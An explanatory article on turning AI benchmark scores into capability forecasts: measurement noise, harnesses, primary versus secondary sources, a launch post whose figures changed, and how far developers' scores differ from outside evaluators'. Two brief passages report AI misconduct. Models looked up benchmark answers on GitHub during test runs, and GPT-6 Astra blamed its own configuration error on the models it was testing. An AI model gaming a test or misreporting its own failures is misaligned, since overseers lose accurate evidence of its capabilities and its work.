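# Evidence for AI capability forecasts: primary sources, secondary reporting and unverified priors

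## How a capability forecast is built from evidence

A capability forecast is a claim about what artificial intelligence (AI) systems will be able to do at some later date, such as pass a certain exam by next summer or do a bookkeeper's job within five years. Research groups, companies, governments and prediction markets produce these forecasts, and people use them to decide what to fund, what to regulate and how soon to prepare. Most forecasts start from a capability estimate, a statement of what an AI system can do now. This is usually a test score together with the test conditions.

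A tester runs a model on a set of tasks and gets a score, the tester's employer publishes it, and journalists and database editors pass it on. A forecaster then takes the score as a starting value, adds a growth rate, and applies a rule about what the score means outside the test. In a hypothetical case, a developer releases a model and announces that it solves 72% of a set of 500 programming tasks. Researchers have measured most of the errors that could affect a real score like this one.

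### From the run to the score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare AI systems. SWE-bench Verified, for a long time the standard benchmark for programming, has 500 tasks from real open-source projects. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the model receives a description of a problem and the code from before it was fixed, then writes a patch, or change to the code. Software applies the patch and runs two sets of tests, one to check that the problem is gone and one to check that nothing else broke. A score of 72% means that 360 of the 500 patches passed both sets of tests.

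Benchmark scores depend partly on luck. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites earlier work in which ten runs of one unchanged setup on SWE-bench Verified differed by up to 6 points. A developer who got 72% on a single run might therefore have got 69% or 75%, and one who reports the best of five runs overstates the model's performance. The number of tasks also affects how precise a score is. If the benchmark's 500 tasks are treated as a random sample of similar programming problems, a score of 72% has a standard error of √(0.72 × 0.28 / 500), or about 2 points, and a 95% interval of roughly 68% to 76%. Scores on smaller benchmarks are less precise. In Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, one model's average on a 198-question science test ranged from 74% to 80% as the testers varied the prompt and the randomness setting, and even that gap was not statistically significant.

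A model's score also depends on the harness (often called a scaffold), the software around the model during a test. The harness includes the model's instructions, tools and limits, and the method for trimming conversations that grow too long. Tools alone can make a large difference. *You're reading LLM leaderboards wrong*, a 2026 conference paper, reports that OpenAI's o4-mini fell from 74% to 38% on a materials-science benchmark when the testers removed its tools.

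The importance of the choice between two decent harnesses is disputed. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that on long tasks, among models of similar strength, the harness often matters more than the model. Their clearest example is Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified. The model scored 45.9% in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own product, while the six leading models were only 4.9 points apart in the standard harness.

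Liu and Han object that almost all such comparisons rest on single runs, which can't separate the harness's effect from chance. They tested seven models in three harnesses, then repeated runs with nothing changed. On the 45 hardest tasks, swapping the harness changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, and so did repeating the run. On a larger set, they could rule out a difference of more than 5 points in eight of twelve comparisons. Among the exceptions, the OpenCode harness scored 8 to 9 points below the others with one model and 14 points above another harness with a different model. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), which pools many benchmarks, puts the range due to the model at 5.2 times the range due to the harness.

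These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the Harbor models differ widely in strength, whereas Zhang and colleagues limit their claim to models that are nearly equal. The harness is probably a minor problem for someone tracking progress over several years, but it can determine which of two autumn releases comes out ahead. The hypothetical 72% might well be 67% or 77% in another harness, and occasionally the difference would be much larger.

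Scores also depend on the practical details of how a test is run. Anthropic ran one benchmark with six allowances of computing resources, keeping the model, harness and tasks the same, and success rates rose with the allowance. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks for two of its models because of infrastructure problems. If the invented developer did the same, its 72% would mean 343 tasks solved, and counting the 23 missing tasks as failures would lower the score to 69%. When Liu and Han left internet access on in early runs, DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the real fix from the code-sharing site GitHub in 71% of their trials, so Liu and Han discarded those runs.

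The benchmark itself may also be faulty. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken. Some have overly strict tests that reject correct solutions, while others have tests that let unfinished work pass, so the faults can lower or raise a score. The best scores on the benchmark had risen to 80.3%. By that estimate, a model that solved only the sound tasks would have scored at most about 70%, so the top-scoring model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones.

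### From the score to the reader

Forecasters rarely see the run itself, so they rely on what someone wrote about it. The wordings below are invented to show how each kind of source might report the 72%.

| Source | Who produces it | How the score might appear | Error to watch for |
|---|---|---|---|
| System card | The developer, documenting its tests at release | "72%, mean of five runs, own harness, 477 tasks" | Conditions that suit the model |
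| Launch post | The developer, announcing the product | "72%, a new record" | Only the flattering results |
| Evaluator's report | An outside testing group | "66% in a standard harness" | Too little effort to get the model's best work |
| Leaderboard | The benchmark's authors | "1st place: 72%" | Different harnesses in one ranking |
| Aggregator | A site that collects scores | "72% (developer), 66% (evaluator)" | Figures that are not comparable, side by side |
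| News story | A journalist | "AI fixes 72% of software bugs" | The benchmark turns into the world |
| Commentary | Bloggers, analysts, vendors | "Programmers are finished" | The score turns into an opinion |

Sources in the upper rows tend to keep more of the test conditions. For example, OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, at roughly 40 minutes per task in a simulation. The newsletter Latent Space opened its piece on the launch with scores of 97.6% on one benchmark and 99.9% on another, without giving the test conditions, alongside an OpenAI executive's remark that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is here.

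Some aggregators also run tests, which can make them more useful than their place in the table suggests. Epoch AI labels the source of each of its figures. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, the developer reported 65% on a science benchmark, while Epoch AI's own average over 16 runs was 55%. Epoch AI attributed the gap to test settings but could not tell which ones, because testers often don't report their prompt and randomness setting.

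### From the score to the forecast

The simplest forecast is a straight line. With a starting value S₀, a growth rate g in points per year and a target T, the waiting time is (T − S₀) / g. Suppose the forecaster believes scores on the invented benchmark start at 72% and rise by 12 points a year. They would then reach 90% in a year and a half. If the true starting value is 66%, they would take two years. If the starting value is right but growth is really 8 points a year, they would take two years and three months.

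An error in the starting value shifts the forecast date by the error divided by the growth rate, g, however distant the target is, but an error in g shifts the date more when the target is further away. When progress is fast, an error in the starting value has little effect. Scores on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, about 7 points a month, and at that pace a 6-point error moves the date by less than a month.

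That pace could not have lasted, since a score cannot pass 100%. Forecasters get around this limit by combining many benchmarks into one open-ended scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) does so, finds that the best models gain 0.55 units a year (about the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5), and projects a level of around 4.4 units by October 2028. The projection assumes a constant rate of progress, which would change if, for instance, AI began to speed up AI research, a possibility the paper raises.

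Other measures grow by doubling. One is the time horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The testing group METR found that it doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) is a review for the research institute RAND that language models mostly drafted and people checked. It forecasts AI that can carry out week-long projects in the late 2020s if the long-run pace holds, or in late 2026 to early 2027 if a recent acceleration lasts.

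Forecasters have to choose even the starting value. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's model led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall on Epoch AI's combined index, but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software engineering. A forecast about programming should start from the software engineering scores. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put Fable 5.1 at 166 overall, two points above Lee's figure, presumably because Epoch re-estimates the index as new results come in.

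The last part is the rule that links a score to real ability, and it is often the weakest. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of projects behind SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 AI-written patches without knowing who or what had written them. They would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the automated tests. Because reviewers are fussy and inconsistent, METR also had them judge human patches that the projects had accepted. They approved only 68% of those, and METR scaled the AI results to match. After that correction, the reviewers' approval rate was still about 24 percentage points below the automated score. The same gap would lower the invented model's score from 72% to 48%.

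The 24-point gap can't be assumed to be constant. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors can usually revise their work after review, and the newest model dates from 2025. METR also found weak evidence that the reviewers' figure rises more slowly than the automated one, but this mostly disappears when only record-setting models are counted. Secondary reporting can also distort the gap. Tessl, a software vendor, wrote that the reviewers' decisions were "about 24% lower", but 24% off 72% is 55%, not the 48% that a 24-point drop gives.

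### Priors and updating

Before reading the announcement of 72%, a forecaster already has some opinion about how good the model is likely to be. That opinion, expressed as a probability, is called a prior. Bayes' rule gives how much the new evidence should change it.

Suppose a forecaster starts with a 30% probability for the hypothesis that the model would solve at least 70% of the tasks if an outsider ran it in a standard harness. In 100 launches like this one, the hypothesis would be true in 30 and false in 70. Suppose also that a reliable source reports a score above 70% in 90% of the true cases and 10% of the false ones. That makes 27 correct reports and 7 wrong ones, so after reading such a report the forecaster should raise the probability to 27/34, or 79%. An unreliable source also reports a high score in 90% of the true cases, but it does so in 70% of the false ones too, because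 it picks the best run and the most favorable harness. That makes 27 correct reports and 49 wrong ones, so a report from this source should raise the probability to only 27/76, or 36%, even if its wording is identical to the reliable source's.

In general the odds after the evidence equal the odds before it, multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the report is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Here the ratio is 9 for the reliable source and about 1.3 for the other. Multiplying by 9 a second time, because a newspaper has repeated the reliable report, would push the belief to 97% on no new evidence at all. (Whether a second source really adds anything depends on its independence, which is a separate matter from being first-hand.)

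The result depends heavily on the prior. Someone who started at 5% would reach only 32% after the same reliable report. The 32% is reasonable if the 5% came from a record of past launches, but much less so if it came from a hunch. Sarma and colleagues note the same problem in models of AI timelines, where the calculations may do little to change the minds of people who start with different beliefs about key quantities.

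### Scores, work and general AI

The evidence a forecaster needs depends on what they want to predict. Forecasting a benchmark score takes little more than past scores from comparable runs. Even broken tasks do little harm if they stay broken in the same way. These forecasts can also be checked within months.

Forecasts of how well AI will do real work need evidence from tests on real work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave AI models tasks from their own organisation and graded the output as they would a colleague's. The best two models met 65% of the requirements on average. This is not the same as completing 65% of the tasks, because work that meets only two-thirds of its requirements is sent back for revision. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit too low, which caused 22% of the runs to return no answer, and then reported the failures as a finding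 about the models being tested. Hong, Burnham and Bye had dropped one task, making basic charts, because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try. A month later, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six newer and older models, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard for employees.

A forecast date for general AI can depend more on the definition than on all the measurements. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists, when it is widely used and when it affects society, which may be decades apart. They also cite a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. A score of 72% on a programming benchmark has little bearing on this 69-year gap between two wordings. No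 forecast of general AI's arrival has yet been settled by the event, so forecasters have no track record on this question, and a good record on short, well-defined questions may not carry over.

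## What makes a source primary, and why primary does not mean independent

A primary source for a capability estimate is a document by whoever ran the test or made the observation. A secondary source reports a result that someone else produced. The usual advice to prefer primary sources is mostly sound, but it tends to conflate four properties that a source can have separately.

### Four properties

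Closeness to the measurement is what makes a source primary. The author ran the test or saw the event, rather than reading about it.

Independence means that the author has no stake in the result, and also that the figure does not rest on the same measurement as another source. A source can meet one condition without meeting the other. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, compiles the Intelligence Index. Its *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives OpenAI's model a score of 61 on that index. OpenAI's launch post gives 61.2, but Artificial Analysis made the only measurement and OpenAI repeated it, so the second figure does not independently confirm the first.

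A result is reproducible if its author documents the test well enough for an outsider to rerun it and check.

A complete source reports everything the author tried that bears on the claim, including the failures. Announcements that AI has solved an open problem in mathematics usually omit the failures. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, call such announcements "a numerator without a denominator", because outsiders don't know how many problems the models attempted. They gave five AI systems the same 68 open problems, with a budget of $300 for each. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%), and the other four solved none.

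OpenAI's internal hallucination benchmark, which tests how often a model makes things up, is a primary source with few other strengths. It isn't independent, because OpenAI ran the test on its own model. In *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) quotes two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, who complain that the system card doesn't even give the number of test items. The launch post also gives only the best score across all effort settings.

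A news story can be independent without being a primary source. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Anthropic's model scored 88% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-level mathematics. The Decoder sells no models, and the figure is independent of Anthropic because it came from Epoch AI's own test. But the story is second-hand and covers only a few scores, and readers can't rerun the test because most of the problems are private.

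A score can also be reproducible even when it appears in a second-hand, selective document written by a competitor. OpenAI reports in its launch post that Claude Opus 5 scored 70.2% on OSWorld 2.0, the computer-use test. According to a footnote, the benchmark's authors reproduced the Claude result on their official leaderboard with the official settings, so someone who distrusts OpenAI can start by checking the leaderboard.

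A source that is neither primary nor independent can still give a complete comparison. OpenAI's table includes Intelligence Index scores for all six models, including the three Claude models that beat Astra. OpenAI didn't run that test, had an obvious interest in the results, and gave no details that would let anyone repeat it. The table's row for the Coding Agent Index, from the same evaluator, has no score for Claude Fable 5.1, although Artificial Analysis reported on launch day that Fable 5.1 led that index with 70, three points above Astra. OpenAI may have compiled its table before that score was available, but the cell was still blank a week later.

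Few sources have all four properties. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, comes close. In October it gave five systems ten problems and 24 hours each, with no human help, and 30 expert reviewers graded the anonymised answers. The organisers then published the problems, the human and AI solutions, the source code, the referee reports, the costs and the logs. The best system solved nine problems, and an entrant built on an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) solved none. Because the solutions are now public, a future model may have been trained on them, and a rerun next year would not be quite the same test.

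### Primary for one figure, secondary for the next

Whether a source is primary depends on who ran the test, so the same document can be primary for some figures and secondary for others. OpenAI's launch post is primary for Astra's score on OpenAI's internal tests. It is secondary for the Claude score on OSWorld, which OSWorld's creators produced, and even for Astra's own score on the Intelligence Index.

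A company's post can also be a primary source for a competitor's performance. Forlini writes that OpenAI usually takes rivals' scores from published leaderboards, but for HealthBench Professional, a medical benchmark, it ran the Claude models itself and used its own GPT-5.4 as the grader. Anthropic neither ran the test nor chose the grader. On two other benchmarks, the scores listed for Claude Fable come from Mythos, a version of the model with fewer safeguards. OpenAI's post discloses these details only in its footnotes.

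System cards also mix primary and secondary evidence. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on tests by the UK's AI Security Institute and by Apollo Research, an outside testing group. The card is a secondary source for those results, and a reader who wants the primary source has to check whether the testers published anything themselves.

### An evaluator with a funder

FrontierMath shows how a source can be primary and expert without being fully independent. Epoch AI writes the problems and runs the tests. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned 300 of the problems and owns them. OpenAI has the problems and solutions, except for a set of 50 for which it was to receive only the problems. Epoch AI may test any model and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with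 anyone else.

Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024 without naming OpenAI as its sponsor, because the contract required OpenAI's permission first. OpenAI gave permission shortly before it announced its o3 model in December, with a FrontierMath score among the results. Epoch AI then named OpenAI as a partner but did not explain who owned the problems or could see the solutions. Many of the mathematicians who had written problems had not known about the deal, and Epoch AI later conceded that it should have been more open with them. Its staff also said that OpenAI had agreed, but only verbally, not to train on the material.

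The 50 held-back solutions were meant to let Epoch AI check whether a model did worse on problems whose answers its developer lacked. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Paul Romer objected that OpenAI would still own and see the questions under this deal. He had wanted a test on problems that nobody at OpenAI had seen in advance. His objection has some merit, because a company with the questions can pay mathematicians to answer them, but getting a high score that way would be slow, expensive and much less convenient than already having the answers.

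One worry is that Epoch AI might favor its funder, OpenAI, but its published results count against this. The Decoder reports that in Epoch AI's own test, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by 13 points on the hardest tier. Another worry is that OpenAI's exclusive access to part of the benchmark gives its models an advantage over other developers' models. The same result shows that any such advantage was too small to keep OpenAI in front, but not that there was none. Epoch AI now discloses both the funding and the access on the benchmark's page, so readers can take the conflict into account, which the first readers in 2024 could not.

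### The launch post that changed

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI published its launch post for GPT-6 Astra shortly after 2 p.m. Eastern time, withdrew it, and republished it later that afternoon with different numbers. Forlini, a reporter at Fortune, compared the copies that an internet archive had saved. The hallucination figure was the same in the first five copies, saved between 2:23 and 3:11 p.m. By the sixth, saved at 5:20 p.m., that figure and four other metrics had changed. The table shows those changes alongside a copy of the post from 5 September. GPT-5.6 Sol is Astra's predecessor.

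| Figure | First snapshot | After the post returned | Copy of 5 September | Whom the change helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate, Astra (lower is better) | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% | Astra |
| Hallucination rate, Sol (lower is better) | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% | Sol |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 78% | 87.8% | Astra |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, Sol | 83% | 80.5% | 83% | Astra |
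| ExploitBench (June–August 2026), Sol | 5.5% | 11.5% | 5.5% | Sol |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (programming), Astra | 57.7% | 57.9% | 57.9% | Astra |
| HealthBench Professional, Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.6% | 58.1% | 58.1% | Anthropic |
| HealthBench Professional, Claude Opus 5 | 54.5% | 56.4% | 56.4% | Anthropic |

Four of the eight changes favored Astra, and the other four favored a competing model. OpenAI reversed five of them. Of the three that remained, one raised Astra's score by 0.2 points and the others raised scores for Anthropic's models by 1.5 and 1.9, so their overall effect was slightly unfavorable to OpenAI. But the temporary errors were in the post on launch evening, when many people were reading it for the first time. Astra's lead over Fable 5.1 in mathematics was then 19.6 points, twice the 9.8 points in the first version and in the copy of 5 September.

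There were other changes before and after these. A draft that OpenAI sent to journalists under embargo gave Astra 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of abstract reasoning, and the published post gave 99.9%. When Forlini's article came out on the evening of 4 September, Fable 5.1's mathematics score was 83%, and it later returned to 87.8%. By 10 September OpenAI had also raised the older Claude Fable 5's score on the same test from 87.8% to 90.2%.

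OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact model version, the harness and the run. It said it had made fixes so that the figures were its "best estimate of available model performance". It first blamed the withdrawal on a software bug, then on an internet outage, and finally on a reason it couldn't disclose but said was unrelated to the benchmark figures. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, was not surprised that scores were changing so close to a launch. Reuel and Hardy were more suspicious, and noted that a company can quickly rerun a test under different conditions and that doing so helps its marketing.

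Noise can explain some of this. Epoch AI keeps 41 of the Tier 4 problems private, so one problem is worth about 2.4 points, and Sol's dip from 83% to 80.5% is a single problem. Noise is a weaker explanation for Fable 5.1's drop of four problems. It is also a weaker explanation for a hallucination rate that halved and then returned to exactly its old value, which looks more like someone swapping one set of results for another. Overall, the pattern suggests confusion more than deception, since a company trying to deceive its readers would be unlikely to have raised its rivals' health scores in the same edit.

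The strangest figure is from ExploitBench, an internal test of breaking into software. OpenAI told Fortune that it might go back to 5.5% for Sol because the 11.5% came from a reasoning level that customers couldn't buy. It did go back, but in a footnote it calls the 5.5% an artifact of a limit on the number of turns that customers using the highest setting would not face. The new model, Astra, scored 39%, which is about seven times Sol's score if the 5.5% is used and a little over three times if the 11.5% is used.

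Forlini's article is a primary source for the fact that the figures changed, because Forlini made the comparison. It is a secondary source for the scores themselves, and it makes a small error of the kind that retelling produces, giving the published ARC-AGI-3 score as 99.99%. Newspapers also have interests. The headline is about boosts to Astra's figures, though half the changes went the other way, as the article partly explains.

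The launch post for Fable 5.1 listed its mathematics score as 87.8%, 78% and 83% at different times, so a link to the post doesn't show which figure a forecaster saw. A citation of a web page therefore needs an archived copy and a date, and on a launch day the hour as well. Chen would also like companies to report what changed in the test whenever they revise a score.

### How common the mixture is

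The confusion in Astra's launch was unusual, but developers often present scores from several origins side by side. Türkoğlu (2026), in *The novelty exposed*, examined 40 technical reports on open-weight models, a random sample, balanced by year, of the 64 suitable reports that a widely used software library links to. In 22 of them, the developers had copied some or all of the comparison scores from other reports. The developers had rerun the comparison models under one setup in only 8 reports, and only 8 included any third-party evaluation.

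Sometimes a developer has to copy a score, for instance when it can't run a rival's model. A difference between the copied score and one the developer measured itself may come from the models, the test conditions or both.

Two of the reports show that a source can have some of the four properties without the others. OLMoE discloses its training data, the amount of it and the computing power used, but reports only evaluations that its developers ran themselves. Mistral 7B also reports its developers' own tests, including reruns of all the comparison models, and mentions an independent human evaluation, but it gives none of those training details. An outsider could come much closer to rebuilding OLMoE, although Mistral 7B has at least some support from people who didn't make it.

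Two language models did the coding for the study, a third settled their disagreements, and a script checked that every quotation appeared in the report. No person has checked the results. The coders agreed fairly well on copied scores, reruns and third-party tests, with values from 0.73 to 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The sample leaves out 80 model designs with no linked paper. Türkoğlu describes these as the least documented, so practice across all open-weight releases may well be worse. The study does not cover closed models such as Astra.

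### The argument for going to primary sources

If primary sources are so often interested and incomplete, the advice to prefer them needs an argument. It can be put in three premises:

1. Retelling a result tends to lose the conditions of the test.
2. The first document states those conditions.
3. The interest of the first document's author does less harm than retelling does.

If all three hold, a forecaster will make fewer mistakes by going to the first document.

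Secondary reports that lose the conditions behind a score are easy to find. The software vendor Vellum took its ExploitBench scores from OpenAI's announcement and listed Fable 5.1 at 70%, but in OpenAI's table, as of 5 September, the 70% belongs to Claude Opus 5. The best-known case is less clear-cut. The day after the launch, The Next Web (2026) compared Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with Sol's 7.8%. Two days later, the same site published *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026), which explained that the figures came from different harnesses and that Astra had scored 62.7% in the standard one. The article also noted that the site had published the mismatched comparison.

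The comparison was OpenAI's to begin with, though. Both figures stand in one row of its table, with a footnote on Astra's harness and nothing on Sol's. Someone who had read only the launch post would have known less than someone who went on to read Constantin. A good secondary source can set several primary ones side by side and restore what each of them left out. (It can also slip again. The summary attached to Constantin's article for search engines reads as if ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, had revised the metrics, when it was OpenAI.)

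Some first documents state the conditions, but many don't. The number of items in the hallucination test is unknown, only 4 of the 40 reports that Türkoğlu studied mention more than one training run or give a spread across runs, and developers keep some of their evidence unpublished. A condition missing from the first document will also be missing from any retelling that only copies it, but a reporter who asks questions can find it. For example, OpenAI's remark about a reasoning level that customers couldn't buy reached the public through Fortune.

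Whether a developer's self-interest distorts evidence less than secondhand retelling does is an empirical question without an obvious answer. Readers know which way a developer's interest pulls and can discount for it, whereas a careless summary can be wrong in any direction. But that interest also affects which model, setting and run the developer chooses to report, and even a faithful reading of the document won't uncover this. In 2025, Meta denied reports that it had inflated its Llama 4 model's scores by testing an internal version. Forlini recounts that Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later admitted that the company had "fudged" the results.

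The errors already described don't support the premise either. Tessl's confusion of percentages with percentage points changed a score by about 7 points, while Anthropic's own figure for Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 10 points above Epoch AI's. Two cases are too few to settle the matter, and the second gap may come from innocent differences in settings.

Often an outsider has also run the test and published a report, so readers don't have to choose between an interested author and a retelling. ARC Prize and Artificial Analysis both published their own results for Astra on the day of the launch. Where such a report exists, the developer's document is still the best place to learn what the developer did, but that is no reason to prefer its score to the outsider's.

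## How accurate developers' own scores are

The most direct way to check whether developers overstate their models' abilities is to compare their scores with an outsider's for the same models on the same benchmarks. At least two projects have done this for more than a few models. One found an average gap of less than a point, and the other a gap of five points.

### Eight models on one science test

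Epoch AI compared developers' published scores with its own on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions with four possible answers each. For each of eight developers, it used the best model released between 2023 and 2025 that it had tested. Mistral hadn't published a score, so Epoch used a third party's figure that Mistral had endorsed.

| Model | Developer's score | Outside score | Gap | Standard error | z | p |
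|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| R1 (DeepSeek) | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 | −0.06 | 0.95 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
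| Qwen 3 (Alibaba) | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 | 0.15 | 0.88 |
| Mistral Large 2407 (Mistral) | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 | −1.00 | 0.32 |

The z column is the gap divided by the standard error of the outside score. The p column is the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in either direction. A p-value below 0.05 is conventionally considered significant, and the lowest here is 0.32. Epoch AI concludes that systematic overestimation is rare.

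Individually, the eight tests are too weak to rule out small inflation in developers' scores. With a standard error of 3.2, the test would have flagged DeepSeek's score only if it was more than 6 points too high. If every developer had added 3 points to its score, all eight scores would still have passed.

Pooling the gaps gives a much stronger test. They add up to 5.3 points, so the mean is 5.3 / 8, or about +0.7. Its standard error is the square root of the sum of the eight squared standard errors, divided by eight, which is 7.65 / 8, or just under 1 point. The 95% interval is therefore about −1.2 to +2.5. An average inflation of 5 points is very unlikely on this test because it is more than four standard errors above the mean. Leaving out Mistral raises the mean to +1.1 but doesn't change the conclusion.

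This calculation ignores the developers' own sampling error because the z-test treats each published score as exact. If each developer's score carried a random error as large as the outsider's, the pooled standard error would rise to about 1.4 and the interval would run from −2.0 to +3.3, which still excludes 5.

The standard errors in the table can also overstate the uncertainty in the gaps. Most of them seem to reflect the small number of questions. For DeepSeek's 71.7%, for example, √(0.717 × 0.283 / 198) gives the listed 3.2 points. But the developer and the outsider used the same 198 questions, so an easy or hard selection affects both scores and mostly cancels out of the gap between them. The eight gaps do vary less than the standard errors suggest, with a standard deviation of only 1.6 points. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), a statistical guide to such tests, recommends comparing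 two models question by question for this reason. The same method would work for two tests of one model, but it requires the individual answers from both sides, and a launch post usually gives only the total.

A bias in the outsider's own setup would be harder to deal with, because it would affect all eight gaps and averaging would not remove it. The way evaluators test may also produce some of the agreement. Epoch AI says that people who test open models through other companies' servers have to experiment a lot, trying to replicate known scores. An evaluator who keeps debugging until the result matches the developer's figure is less independent, even with no stake in the outcome.

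The mean gap also depends on which models are compared. For Anthropic, the table uses Opus 4.1 rather than the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose published score was 10 points above the outside one. Replacing Opus 4.1 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet would raise the mean gap from 0.7 to 1.7 points.

### 194 pairs from three databases

SPAR's *Close, But How Close?* (2026) reports results less favorable to developers. Sam Donahue, a fellow at SPAR, an AI safety research fellowship, made the comparison in March 2026 as part of a project on American and Chinese models. Across 194 pairs of scores on 15 benchmarks, the developers' scores were 5.0 points higher on average, with a 95% interval of 3.51 to 6.55.

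SPAR's *How We Built This* lists three sources of scores. LLM Stats, a site that collects developers' announcements, supplied 2,315, and Artificial Analysis supplied 5,031 from its own tests. Epoch AI's database added 353, about half of them from developers. Most of the work was deciding which scores belonged together, because the same model often has a different name in each source. A language model first grouped the names of developers, then the names of models within each developer, and gave every match a confidence value. For matches below 0.85, it answered the same question three more times, with more randomness each time. If the three answers agreed, the match was kept. Otherwise, it was reviewed manually or removed from the data. The same procedure was used to match benchmark names and to separate different years of one exam.

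Each remaining pair was then rated on whether its two scores came from the same model version, the same benchmark version and the same test method. Pairs that matched on all three were rated gold, pairs with one uncertain match silver, and pairs with openly different methods bronze.

The check on test methods is the weakest part. Software compared the settings when the sources recorded them. When they didn't, a language model judged whether the methods matched. The settings are usually missing. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes a database of about 102,000 published results, with 180 combinations of model and benchmark that both a developer and an outsider had reported. The outsiders' entries included an average of 16.6% of the basic settings needed for a rerun, and the developers' entries included none. The language model in SPAR's pipeline must often have had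 very little information, so some of the 194 pairs probably compare a score with tools to a score without them.

Donahue's project reports that an audit of its method found 27 problems. The serious ones include a bias towards reasoning versions of models, rough rules for putting scores on one scale, and an arbitrary cut-off for outliers. A single model, Gemini 3 Flash, did the verification. SPAR refers readers to a full paper for the complete list, but that paper does not appear to be public.

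The website is also inconsistent in places. Its worked example compares two scores for the model MiMo-V2-Flash on GPQA Diamond, 83.7% from the developer and 83.5% from Artificial Analysis. The website describes this 0.2-point gap as typical of the average bias, which is 25 times as large. For the difference between American and Chinese developers, the results page gives a p-value of 0.29 without naming the test, while Donahue (2026), in *About This Project*, gives 0.13 from a Mann–Whitney test, which compares the ranks of the gaps rather than their averages. Both pages give 194 pairs, but they count different numbers of models (447 and 449) and benchmarks (291 and 350), so they may describe different versions of the data.

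Neither p-value is significant, but that doesn't show that the two countries' developers are equally accurate. If the pairs split evenly between the countries and individual gaps vary by about 11 points, the difference between the two averages would have a standard error of 1.6 points, and a test would miss a real difference of 3 points about half the time. The data give no good reason to distrust Chinese developers more than American ones, but they don't rule out a modest difference in either direction.

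The figure of 11 points comes from the published interval, which is 3.04 points wide. That width implies a standard error of 3.04 / 3.92, or 0.78, and multiplying by √194 gives a standard deviation of about 10.8 points for a single gap. This calculation assumes that the pairs are independent. They are not fully independent, because one model can appear on several benchmarks and one developer's habits affect all its models. If the interval already allows for this dependence, the standard deviation is below 11 points, and if it doesn't, the interval around 5.0 is too narrow.

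The gaps vary so widely that the average gap is a poor guide to any particular score. If the gaps followed a bell curve, the developer's figure would be below the outsider's in about a third of the pairs. The real distribution is skewed to the right, so the share may differ. Subtracting 5 points from every developer's score would hardly help a forecaster predict an outsider's result, since the root-mean-square error would fall only from about 12 points to about 11.

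### Question sets and agent tests

The two studies measured gaps on different kinds of test, so their results can differ without conflicting. The eight GPQA gaps vary by 1.6 points, whereas eight gaps drawn at random from SPAR's 194 should vary by roughly 11.

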